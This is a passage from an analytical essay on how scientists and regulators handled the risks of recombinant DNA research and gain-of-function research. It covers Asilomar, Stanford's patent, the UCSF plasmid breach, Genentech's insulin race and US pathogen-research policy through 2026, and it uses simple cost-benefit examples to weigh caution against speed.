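| A rival would supply the product | $50 million | $20 million | Goes ahead | Waiting |
| The product has no substitute | $50 million | $150 million | Goes ahead | Going ahead |
| The product has no substitute and the developer keeps 2.2% of its value | $3.3 million | $150 million | Waits | Going ahead |

A developer hurries too much if it bears a larger share of the losses from delay than of the harm, and is too cautious if it bears a smaller share. If the two shares are equal, it chooses as society would.

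Nordhaus's figure is weaker support for the defence than it seems, however. It is an average over most of the economy, and he notes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of their products while their patents last. More importantly, it measures what innovators keep as a group. In a race, much of what one innovator loses by waiting goes to another. Innovators could together keep only 2.2% of the value they create, while each still stood to lose nearly all its expected profit by coming second. The estimate therefore supports the worry about excessive caution mainly where a developer has no close rival.

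### Why two Harvard professors distrusted regulation

Nobody in 1975 could have supplied the numbers this rule needs for recombinant DNA, and small mistakes in them matter. If the test in the example cuts the probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, the harm avoided is only $10 million, and society should not wait even when delay costs it $20 million. In *The Regulation of Genetic Engineering* (1975), Stephen Breyer and Richard Zeckhauser, who taught law and political economy respectively at Harvard, warned that people are likely to misjudge such small probabilities badly. They wrote mainly about altering and cloning human beings, but they meant much of their argument to cover genetic research in general.

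P2 describes how many people may each use a technique that benefits them personally but together harm society. It also explains why the public would find this hard to resist. Research projects promise apparently tangible benefits, such as a treatment for an inherited disease, while the possible harms look speculative, so the people who want a ban will rarely gather enough political support, even if they are the more farsighted.

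Yet Breyer and Zeckhauser thought that, for the time being, the federal government should do little more than encourage study and debate, apart from protecting patients and the subjects of experiments. In their view, a ban would threaten free inquiry and be hard to enforce, because scientists could work abroad or in secret. An expert agency would give way to the same popular pressure as everybody else, and agencies had proved poor at settling conflicts of values and at fitting rules to particular cases. Breyer and Zeckhauser preferred local panels that included lay people, together with public discussion and the disapproval of colleagues.

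Their best evidence came from heart transplants. After Christiaan Barnard's initial success, surgeons around the world rushed to copy him, and many of the operations later seemed unwarranted. Hospitals soon imposed their own moratoria without a global regulator, and only a few outstanding research centres carried on. Professional disapproval corrects mistakes that professionals can see, and a surgeon whose patients die learns about it quickly, as do his colleagues. But much of the external harm that people feared from recombinant DNA would have been hard to detect. A biologist who released a harmful bacterium might never find out, since people could fall ill months later in another city without anyone connecting their illness to the release.

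### Stanford's patent application

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that Morrow, Boyer and Cohen had cloned frog DNA in bacteria, and suggested that bacteria carrying animal or human genes might produce large supplies of insulin. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing, read the article and approached Cohen about a patent. Cohen was reluctant at first. According to GW Law's *Bertram Rowland and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patent*, the patent attorney Bertram Rowland heard that Cohen thought the invention had no commercial application and was only a minor extension of other people's work. Reimers persuaded Cohen by arguing that universities should not leave the profits from their basic research to private industry. Berg had doubts about patenting academic work at all.

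Cohen submitted his description of the invention to the licensing office on 24 June 1974. The Berg letter, which he and Boyer signed, appeared on 26 July. Stanford filed the patent application on 4 November, shortly before the one-year deadline for patenting published work.

None of this broke the moratorium, which did not mention patents. The patent also cannot have been the reason for proposing the moratorium, because Berg's group had met in April, before Reimers read the article. But two people who had asked their colleagues to hold back were now named on a patent application that might earn their universities a great deal of money from the same field.

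Some of the objections came from Cohen and Boyer's own collaborators. Rowland asked Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each written a cloning paper with the pair, to sign statements giving up any claim to be inventors, but both refused. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent the methods when NIH had paid for most of the work. He also wrote to Berg, who was busy preparing for the Asilomar conference.

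Stanford's biochemists discussed the matter with Reimers in Berg's office. In a memorandum of 10 February, two weeks before the conference, Reimers wrote that the difficulty was how other scientists would see Stanford's motives, since it was filing for a patent while advising them to "go slow". The group considered abandoning the patent or handing the invention to an outside body, the Research Corporation. The university went ahead, and its lawyer gave an assurance that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety.

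Most of the biologists at Asilomar seem to have known little about Stanford's patent application. Helling asked Cohen about it during the meeting and, by his own account, Cohen refused to discuss it. But commercial interest was no secret. Company representatives attended, as Cobb (2025) points out in *Money and murder*, and people were already talking about insulin from bacteria. A month after the conference, the Patent Office accepted most of Stanford's claims to the process of making recombinant DNA, but not those to the products. The patent (Cohen, 1980) is dated 2 December 1980.

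Patents gave laboratories more to lose by coming second. A scientist who loses a race for credit still gets only somewhat fewer citations than the winner, but a laboratory that loses a race for a patent gets no rights under it and may have to pay the winner for permission to use a discovery it also made. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists are most tempted to finish early when the loser gets nothing. The pressure is greatest before a laboratory files its application. Once Stanford had its filing date, it could wait for years with little fear that a faster laboratory would take the invention.

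### Whether a patent could protect the public

Stanford argued that its patent could make the technique safer. At a symposium in June 1976, people in the audience objected to private ownership of gene cloning. Cohen said that Stanford intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines, which did not otherwise bind them. If Stanford had enforced this, companies would have had to pay for precautions that mostly protected other people. Cohen was still uneasy, and a few days later he told Reimers that he would not object if the university dropped the patent.

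In private, Reimers claimed much less for it. In *Licensing Plan*, a confidential draft from that May, Reimers (1976) reasoned that a company would not spend heavily on a product unless it was sure of the right to sell it, so Stanford might discourage some dangerous work by withholding a licence. But Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a contract, nor could it stop a licensee from doing hazardous research or prevent an accident.

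The draft also discussed what Reimers called the public relations hazard. If a dangerous microbe escaped, people might blame the universities for profiting from genetic engineering, even if the licence had nothing to do with the escape. Boyer and Cohen feared for their scientific reputations, and Berg was concerned that people would misread his part in the moratorium. Fear of blame gives a developer some reason to care about accidents that harm other people. It works poorly as a safeguard, though, because a university can also protect itself by staying out of the news. One of Reimers's aims for the licensing programme was to minimise controversy over biological hazards, which a university can do without reducing the hazards.

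His list of possible products shows how much money he thought was at stake. It included hormones, vitamins, antibiotics, industrial enzymes and bacteria that could supply crops with nitrogen. Stanford and the University of California had agreed to split the royalties equally.

### Genentech and the race for insulin

Boyer founded Genentech in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. By mid-year the investment firm Kleiner-Perkins had put in $100,000, which the company spent on the insulin project in Boyer's university laboratory.

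A company that small could have paid for almost none of the damage from a serious accident, because it could not lose more than it owned, whatever a court ordered. In the first invented example, a company with $1 million in assets could pay for at most 0.01% of the damage from a $10 billion accident, so the test worth $100 million to society would be worth no more than $10,000 to the company. A large drug company would have more to lose, so a developer's size affects its reasons for caution as well as its motives for speed.

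Irving Johnson, a senior scientist at the drug maker Eli Lilly, later wrote that the company had stopped its recombinant DNA work until after Asilomar, although the moratorium had no legal force. He had an interest in presenting the company well, and waiting put Lilly at less of a disadvantage while its likely rivals were waiting too. Still, his account is evidence against the idea that businesses always press ahead unless the law stops them.

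Insulin was the obvious first target. Diabetics need regular doses, and drug makers obtained it from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. This supply worked well enough for most patients that a delay of several months in producing human insulin would have harmed them fairly little, but a company could have lost its whole lead over competitors in that time. Insulin was therefore more like a product that a rival could supply than a medicine with no substitute. Delay was more serious for patients who needed some other hormones. Reimers noted that supplies of hormones for treatment were extremely limited because the methods of extracting them were inefficient.

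At least three groups were competing. Howard Goodman and William Rutter ran one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Walter Gilbert ran another at Harvard. Boyer, also at UCSF, led a third for Genentech, and his role there strained his friendly collaboration with Goodman. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory found the young scientists intensely competitive and wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

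### The uncertified plasmid

The best-known breach of those rules happened in Goodman's laboratory early in 1977. Robert Cook-Deegan describes it in detail in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission. Two researchers working under Boyer had designed a plasmid called pBR322, which made cloning much easier and which they expected to pass less readily between bacteria. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it in mid-January, but the director still had to certify it, and the committee wanted more data first.

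Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with news of the approval, and someone there called Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's group who had been in the country for only six months. Ullrich told Rutter that he meant to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. Ullrich began to clone the rat insulin gene in pBR322, and a colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the rat growth-hormone gene, both apparently thinking that approval of the plasmid meant they had permission to use it.

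On 4 February the group learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid. The group made no new clones after that but kept growing and analysing the ones it had, and on 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene. Rutter spoke informally to the deputy director of NIH in mid-March, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified an older and less convenient plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. The group submitted a paper describing experiments with pMB9 on 9 May and held a press conference on 23 May. It first applied for an American patent four days later, according to the Canadian patent of Rutter, Pictet and colleagues (1983).

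The public learned of the breach in September, when *Science* reported it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), other biologists had begun to ask how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules, since a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar work. The researchers claimed at the time that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but about six weeks passed between the meeting on 4 February and the destruction of the bacteria. NIH and the university investigated, and NIH took no further action.

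A lawsuit in the 1990s between the University of California and Eli Lilly over the resulting patent produced much harsher findings. The trial judge concluded that the researchers had knowingly kept using material from the forbidden experiment, and that data in the published paper had come from pBR322, not from pMB9 as the paper claimed. Gilbert, once the group's rival at Harvard, gave the main expert evidence on the data. Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches between the two sets of clones was very unlikely to be due to chance.

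The judge also found that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the material, although Rutter had told a Senate subcommittee the opposite. Goodman approached Lilly on 9 March and met people from Genentech three days later. On 15 March, after calling Genentech about the plasmid, he wrote in his notes: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." These are one trial court's findings, and the university appealed.

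Even if all of them are right, they do not show that money caused the original breach. Ullrich started in January, and the contacts with companies that the judge described began in March. A misunderstood telephone call and the race with Harvard are enough to explain why he started. The commercial motive fits the later silence much better, because an open admission in March might have endangered both the patent and the negotiations. Rutter testified that he had spoken to the deputy director in a way meant to convey the facts without creating a duty to disclose them formally. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee learned of the matter in May, from a technician's rumour. NIH relied on laboratories to report their own mistakes, and a valuable patent gave a laboratory a strong reason not to.

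The experiments harmed nobody. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322, when used in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. Ullrich had switched to a less safe plasmid to comply with the rules. The larger risk was to other scientists. Congress was considering strict laws on recombinant DNA that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have helped to pass them. Laboratories that had followed the guidelines would then have faced stricter laws partly because of another laboratory's breach.

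### How Genentech avoided the strictest laboratory

Genentech won the race for human insulin by using a synthetic gene, an approach the guidelines had made attractive. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, and Boyer did not want to work in one. He had also seen breaches of the rules disrupt other projects. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, specialists in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope hospital in southern California, to build an insulin gene from chemicals.

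They could do this because biochemists already knew the order of insulin's amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The genetic code links each amino acid to particular groups of three DNA bases, so the chemists could write out a sequence that would produce insulin and then assemble it. NIH had set strict containment for natural human DNA largely because a fragment might include an unknown virus or some other harmful gene, but the synthetic piece contained only what the chemists had put there. Genentech tried the method first on somatostatin, a much smaller hormone, and announced its success in December 1977.

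Insulin followed the next year and was almost certainly announced on 6 September 1978. Yi dates the press conference to 6 September 1979, but this looks like a mistake. He also places the cloning in September 1978 and says that it prompted Lilly to sign a contract with Genentech, and a young company that depended on investors is unlikely to have kept such a result secret for a year. Gilbert's group had meanwhile taken its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it managed to clone only rat genes.

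Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won. Riggs similarly recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Boyer found a method that was quicker and that biologists thought safer, so he did not have to choose between waiting for a P4 laboratory and ignoring the danger. This suggests a reply to the whole argument from incentives. If rules make the more hazardous route slow and expensive, competition may push developers towards a safer one, and society need not give up much speed.

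The reply is right about insulin but not about every way of avoiding a rule. Boyer wanted to escape the containment requirement, and the method that let him do so happened to be safer because the requirement was aimed at unknown DNA. Martin Cline, who later treated two patients abroad without his university's approval, had first planned a similar manoeuvre. He and his colleagues proposed to cut their recombinant DNA into fragments before giving it to patients, so that the guidelines would no longer apply. Cook-Deegan judges that this was arguably more dangerous than leaving the DNA whole and less likely to help. In both this case and the UCSF group's forced change of plasmid, people adapted to the rules by choosing, or planning to use, something less safe.

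The benefit in Genentech's case may also have been small. Biologists discovered in the late 1970s that the genes of higher organisms contain introns, stretches that a cell has to remove before it can make the protein. Bacteria cannot remove them, so many natural human genes would not have worked in *E. coli* anyway. But nobody could rely on that when Boyer chose the synthetic gene, and his decision was sensible given what people knew then.

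### Ownership after 1980

Three events in 1980 made discoveries in genetics easier to own and sell. In June the Supreme Court decided *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, which concerned an oil-digesting bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty had developed at General Electric. The court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms they had made. Companies could now hope to patent the bacteria they altered as well as the methods of altering them. That month, partly in response to the ruling, leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter to complain that no government body was adequately controlling genetic engineering.

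Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, and their price more than doubled during the first day. The company had not yet sold any insulin. Investors were paying for its lead over competitors, which a long delay for safety work could have destroyed.

Stanford had needed the agreement of its research sponsors before it could license the Cohen–Boyer invention. The Bayh–Dole Act, which Congress passed in December 1980, gave universities a general right to keep patents on federally funded work and encouraged them to license those patents to industry. This gave universities more reason to seek commercial uses for research, and many patients have benefited from the results. It also gave universities a financial stake in how fast their own laboratories worked, while NIH still depended on committees at those same universities to make sure the laboratories followed its rules.

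## The argument that research must proceed for its dangers to be known

Scientists who want to continue risky work say that people need the knowledge, and rarely that they themselves need the credit or the money. This defence usually combines three claims: that knowledge is good in itself, that it will later bring cures, and that only doing the research can show whether it is dangerous. These claims support quite different conclusions, though they are easily treated as one.

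### Three claims about knowledge

If knowledge is good in itself, nearly every experiment does some good as soon as it succeeds, even if nobody uses the result. This gives no reason to prefer the dangerous experiments. It also gives little reason to hurry, because the structure of a frog gene, for example, can be studied just as well in two years.

Delay matters more if the knowledge leads to cures, since patients may die in the meantime. But predicting that a particular line of research will lead to a cure requires evidence about how likely the cure is, how soon it might come and whether a safer route exists. For example, the biologists who expected bacteria to make human insulin were right, but Genentech achieved this without the natural human DNA that worried NIH. According to Fredrickson, the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had asked speakers to say little about benefits. The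 working group on animal viruses still opened its two-page report with the benefits.

The claim that only doing the research can show whether it is dangerous is harder for critics to dismiss, because it appeals to their own concern for safety. AI companies now argue similarly that they must build the most capable models to study them. If the claim is right, a halt that lasts until people understand the hazards would never end, because it would prevent the research they need to understand them.

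### Whether only the research can settle the question

Philippe Kourilsky, a French molecular biologist who voted against the Asilomar statement, later described the problem there as "concentric circles of ignorance". How, he asked, could anyone find out the truth without experimenting, and without taking a minimum of risk? His question suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody knows whether the research is dangerous.
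2. What people already know cannot settle the question.
3. Only the research itself can settle it.
4. Leaving the question open would be worse than taking a small risk to answer it.

The conclusion is that the research should proceed.

The first two premises were true of much recombinant DNA research in 1975. Donald Brown led the Asilomar working group on DNA from eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. His group thought that a cloned piece of this DNA might make the bacterium carrying it produce something toxic, help the bacterium cause disease or live in new places, or get into the cells of a plant or animal and change them. The obvious way to find out was to clone such DNA, but the group was proposing to restrict those experiments. Fredrickson recalls that the members knew this and found it painful. They sorted the experiments into three main levels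 of hazard and assigned containment to each more or less arbitrarily.

The third premise is too strong, however. Recombinant bacteria could harm the public only through a chain of unlikely steps, and biologists could study most of these without any foreign gene. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British specialists, came to Asilomar with experimental evidence that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Since harm required every step, a very low probability for any one would have limited the whole risk. Biologists needed recombinant DNA only to study the last step, what the gene does once it is there, and even that could wait until they had measured the others.

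The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. If the purpose is to learn about a hazard, the argument supports measuring it, in the best containment available, before other experiments begin. A laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene learns very little about whether its bacteria could survive in the human gut. NIH later paid for experiments to measure the risks, but most of the biologists who wanted to resume work in 1975 wanted to do other experiments.

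### What a test is worth

A hypothetical example shows when testing first is worthwhile. Suppose a project is worth 100 to society, in arbitrary units, and has a probability *p* of containing a hazard that would cause a loss of 1,000. A contained test causes a loss of 5, including the delay, and detects 80% of hazards. If the test finds one, the developer drops the project. The test never gives a false alarm and carries no risk of its own.

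Without the test, the project is worth on average

100 − 1,000*p*

With the test, society always pays the 5. If there is no hazard, it then gets the 100. If there is one, the test misses it a fifth of the time, and society ends up with 100 − 1,000, or −900. The average is

−5 + 100(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*(−900) = 95 − 280*p*

Testing first is better than going straight ahead when *p* is greater than 5/720, or about 0.7%. So testing for a hazard is worthwhile even if experts are 99% sure that it does not exist. At a probability of 5%, testing first is worth 81 and going straight ahead is worth 50. Above about 34%, it is better to drop the project without a test, because the test would miss too many hazards.

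The test is valuable only if its result might change the developer's decision, so a developer that would carry on regardless would waste the 5 it spent on testing. A developer that bears little of the harm may be in this position. Suppose it gets the whole 100 but bears only a tenth of the damage. Finding a hazard would save it 100 in damage but lose it a project worth 100, so it won't pay for the test however likely the hazard is. It can honestly say that nobody knows whether the project is dangerous, but it has no reason of its own to find out.

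Much also depends on whether people can stop the harm once they notice it. Engineers can close an unsafe bridge, but nobody can recall a bacterium that has spread through a city. Suppose people notice the damage when it reaches 50 and end the project, losing its value as well. Going ahead then serves as a rough test, and a separate test is worthwhile only if the probability of a hazard is above one in eight. If nobody can stop the damage and it grows to 100,000, the same test is worthwhile at a probability of about one in 16,000.

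| Damage if there is a hazard | Go straight ahead | Test first | Drop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, because people can stop it | below 12.5% | 12.5% to 86% | above 86% |
| 1,000 | below 0.7% | 0.7% to 34% | above 34% |
| 100,000, because nobody can stop it | below 0.006% | 0.006% to 0.5% | above 0.5% |

Irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for testing a project rather than going ahead untested, but also for dropping it rather than testing it. In the last row, a project with a 1% chance of a hazard is not worth testing, because a test that misses one hazard in five leaves too much risk.

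Some biologists have reached a similar conclusion about mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall argued in June 2026 that nobody should make one. If an escape could threaten human existence, they wrote, people must take even the remotest possibility of escape seriously. Wain-Hobson quotes the passage with some surprise in *More tedium to call out*, since he regards both as fierce supporters of experiments that enhance pathogens.

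### Collingridge's dilemma

Early testing requires knowing what to test for, and the British academic David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people usually do not. In what is known as Collingridge's dilemma, a society can easily change or stop a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, jobs, investments and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

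Recombinant DNA fits this pattern fairly well. In April 1974, a group small enough to meet in one room could propose a halt and get one, although its members knew very little about the hazards. By the end of 1980, biologists knew a good deal more, but companies, investors and universities had money at stake, so anyone who wanted to stop the work would have had to overcome much more opposition.

The dilemma is a serious problem for the view that research should go ahead until somebody shows that it is dangerous, because that policy puts off the decision until control is hardest. But it does not show that early restrictions are right, since the people who impose them are also guessing. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. On that advice, it is better to start with strict rules, because laboratories will resist tightening them later but welcome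 loosening them. However, waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a delayed treatment arrives.

### Making pathogens more transmissible

With recombinant DNA, researchers could learn a lot from weakened bacteria and harmless genes. Gain-of-function research, in this debate, means altering a virus or other infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Learning from safer substitutes is much harder in this research, because a successful experiment produces the kind of agent that people fear.

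The modern dispute began in late 2011, when it became known that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Influenza researchers agreed to halt such work, as their predecessors had in 1974, and resumed it in January 2013. The next month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government issued two documents setting out new rules.

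The influenza researchers' case differed from the one at Asilomar. In 1975 biologists wanted to know whether their own technique was dangerous, and any danger would arise only if someone used it. The influenza researchers wanted to know whether nature could produce a virus that spread between people. If it could, the danger would exist whether or not they did the experiments. Not knowing was therefore more dangerous than it had been in 1975, which is a real argument for the research. But if the answer was yes, they would find out by creating such a virus, or something close to it, in a laboratory.

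### Pauses and rules since 2014

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that were likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible. It also commissioned a long report on the risks and benefits, so it was trying to learn about the hazard without doing the experiments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the federal health department began reviewing each such proposal before funding it, following White House guidance from earlier that year.

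In May 2024 the White House widened these rules so that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and long-standing critic of federal policy, gave the new rules an A minus, but he was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the risky work (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

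President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further. NIH responded with a notice (reproduced by the University of Maine) that ended support for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for all other research of this kind. In July ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, complained on behalf of 40 organisations that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research long recognised as essential to public health. The order had promised permanent rules within a few months, but in September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without any.

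The U.S. Government finally issued the rules in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. It bars federal funding for any experiment that seeks or achieves one of them, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. An experiment that might produce such an outcome can still be funded, but only after an independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. P3, the premise that developers can claim benefits while hazards are still uncertain, assumes that uncertainty favours the developer, but under this policy an unproven hazard is enough to delay funding.

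The policy also requires that if an experiment may have unexpectedly become the kind of work it covers, the scientist in charge must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose federal funding for up to five years. In 1977, the San Francisco laboratory that had used an uncertified plasmid waited more than a month before one of its leaders spoke informally to NIH. The new deadline is much shorter, but it still depends mainly on scientists reporting themselves. As a check, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which applicants declare that their work is not of this kind.

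Scientists can generally still design new agents on computers, provided they do not make them. This leaves them some ways to study a danger without any risk that an organism will escape, though a design can itself be dangerous information.

Someone still has to judge in advance what an experiment is likely to do. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is technically possible but highly unlikely. For a very new experiment, experts may have no good basis for choosing between the two, much the same problem that Kourilsky described. Lipsitch, who has advocated stricter controls, thinks the policy could in practice be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply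 it. In its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH said that research it had already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements.

Federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from the rules on a list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The 2026 policy leaves that gap to a working group.

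### What the research has yielded

Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, made the main case for the influenza experiments in 2012. He wrote that "the benefits of such experiments and the resulting knowledge outweigh the risks". He argued that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it.

The research adds to the natural risk rather than replacing it, so comparing the two is less helpful than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a natural pandemic starting is 1% each year, that the research adds 0.01 percentage points, and that both kinds of pandemic would be equally bad. The natural risk is then a hundred times the laboratory risk, but the research is still worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from natural pandemics by more than 1%. It might do that if it led to a good vaccine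 a few weeks sooner, but not if it produced only a list of mutations that nobody acted on.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, sees no benefit in the influenza work. In *The Fauci factor*, he argues that it could never have predicted the next pandemic, and he points out that the next one came from a coronavirus nobody had foreseen. He adds that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that the long report officials commissioned later dealt mainly with the risks. The present government largely agrees. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said when Trump signed the order that such research "does not protect us from pandemics". *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes such research as posing the highest risks to society "without commensurate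 benefits".

Supporters say the experiments help scientists to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota. Responding to the new policy, ASM (2026) predicted that shutting down research in the listed categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead, because banning the research is also risky.

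These are judgements in words and would be hard to quantify. Wain-Hobson asks what the units would be, and thinks lives saved would be very difficult to count. His evidence from COVID is also weaker than he suggests, because work on H5N1 could fail to foresee a coronavirus and still prove useful against H5N1. But H5N1 has not caused a pandemic, so supporters cannot point to one that the work helped to control. The benefits are therefore about as uncertain as the hazards. P3 is right that developers can claim benefits early, but they may wait a very long time to find out whether the claims were true.

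Until then, much depends on who makes the estimate. Fauci's institute had helped pay for the experiments he was defending. In the same article, he said that scientists had a responsibility to address the public's concerns, but warned that the time this took could delay or even stop important experiments.

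## Who wrote the rules and whom they bound

NIH as a whole had been in a position like Fauci's since the 1970s, when it both funded most recombinant DNA research in the United States and wrote the rules for it. This seems to confirm P4, the premise that rule-writers share the developers' interests. But the 1976 rules were strict, so the shared interest did not simply make the rules lax.

### Self-regulation, capture and the dual role

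Under self-regulation, the members of a field write and enforce their own rules. Capture happens when a supposedly independent agency comes to serve the people it regulates, perhaps because its staff depend on them for information or hope to work for them later. An agency with a dual role has a conflict from the start, because it must both promote a field and police it.

Self-regulation, capture and dual roles call for different remedies. A self-regulating body can add outsiders, and an agency at risk of capture can restrict the jobs its officials take after they leave. Neither step does much about a dual role, because even honest officials would still be responsible for both goals. The usual remedy for a dual role is to give the policing to a separate body.

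The 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference were self-regulation. The NIH guidelines were partly self-regulation too, because the committee that drafted them consisted mainly of biomedical researchers (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). But NIH, which issued the guidelines, both promoted research and set rules for it. Regulatory capture is a poor description of this arrangement, since NIH had never been an independent regulator of the field. In 1981, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in *Regulation of Genetic Engineering* that NIH saw its mission as promoting biomedical research and would have a conflict of interest if Congress asked it to regulate everyone. One solution was to have a regulatory agency enforce the guidelines while NIH gave scientific advice.

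Fredrickson, the director of NIH, was open about serving both purposes. He issued the guidelines before NIH had finished an environmental impact statement on them, although he knew this might lead to a lawsuit. He reasoned that having guidelines would be better for the public and would protect scientists' opportunity to continue their experiments. He may have been right about both. A dual role matters most when the two goals conflict, as they did when NIH had to decide whether to punish a laboratory it was funding.

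He also let outsiders comment, though no law required it. On 5 December 1975 the committee finished its draft of the rules in La Jolla, California, and its chairman, Hans Stetten, telephoned him. Stetten came back looking dejected and told the others, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." By the time the hearing took place in February 1976, biologists had already settled most of the technical content, and most of the changes that followed were administrative.

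According to Fogleman's *Regulating Science* (1987), NIH had instructed the drafters to show that scientists were socially responsible, willing to regulate themselves and free of self-interest, which gave them a reason to be strict. As at Asilomar, the wish to avoid outside control could make the rules stricter, so self-interest does not always produce lax rules.

The committee's narrow membership may have had a similar effect. Fredrickson later wrote that the molecular biologists should have consulted more specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. If so, those specialists would probably have argued for looser rules. A committee drawn from one field can therefore make mistakes that hurt that field.

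*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that outsiders gained more influence at the end of 1978, when the committee received 14 new members, six of them non-biologists. The power to appoint members moved from the NIH director to the secretary of the health department, NIH's parent agency. The committee also had to discuss proposed changes in public, although the director still made the final decision.

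### The companies outside the guidelines

Late in 1976, the other federal agencies that supported or conducted recombinant DNA research agreed to apply the NIH guidelines too. The guidelines still did not bind companies that paid for their own work. Johnson reports that most of these companies chose to comply, but NIH had no authority to check whether they did, and it could not threaten to withdraw research funds from a company that received none.

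According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory committee wanted the guidelines to be compulsory for companies. This counts against a simple version of P4, in which rule-makers always try to keep the rules narrow. But it is not strong evidence that the committee set aside its own interests, because university scientists already had to follow the rules and had little to lose if companies did too.

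Enforcement was a small operation even for funded research. In the 1980 financial year, NIH spent about $500,000 administering the guidelines and employed six people full-time to do it. Over 1,000 people elsewhere did some of the work, mostly the scientists themselves and members of their institutions' safety committees.

Other federal laws did not clearly fill the gap, because several required evidence of danger. The workplace safety law applied to recognised hazards and significant risks, but the risks of recombinant DNA were hypothetical. Another law let the Environmental Protection Agency control dangerous "chemical substances". In 1977 the agency's head told a senator that if a bacterium counted as one, every living thing might have to count as well. Two environmental groups had already asked the health secretary to use his powers over communicable disease, but his department declined.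 The uncertainty described in P3 thus helped scientists argue for their research and also kept companies largely outside the law.

If somebody had sued a company, a court would probably still have used the guidelines to decide whether the company had been careful enough, and would almost certainly have counted a breach as negligence. But the victim would have had to show where the microbe came from.

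### Why Congress passed no law

Only Congress could bind companies throughout the country, and in 1977 it seemed likely to do so. Its members introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA over the next two years. The proposals ranged from licensing scientists and laboratories to stopping all the research until its risks had been assessed. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill on 1 April 1977 but soon rewrote it radically.

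Scientists were slow to notice the proposed legislation. On 23 February NIH invited some of their leaders to read passages from it, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalls that a bitter public forum two weeks later ended their remaining indifference. An agency whose only job was to police the field would have had less reason to warn it about a threatening law.

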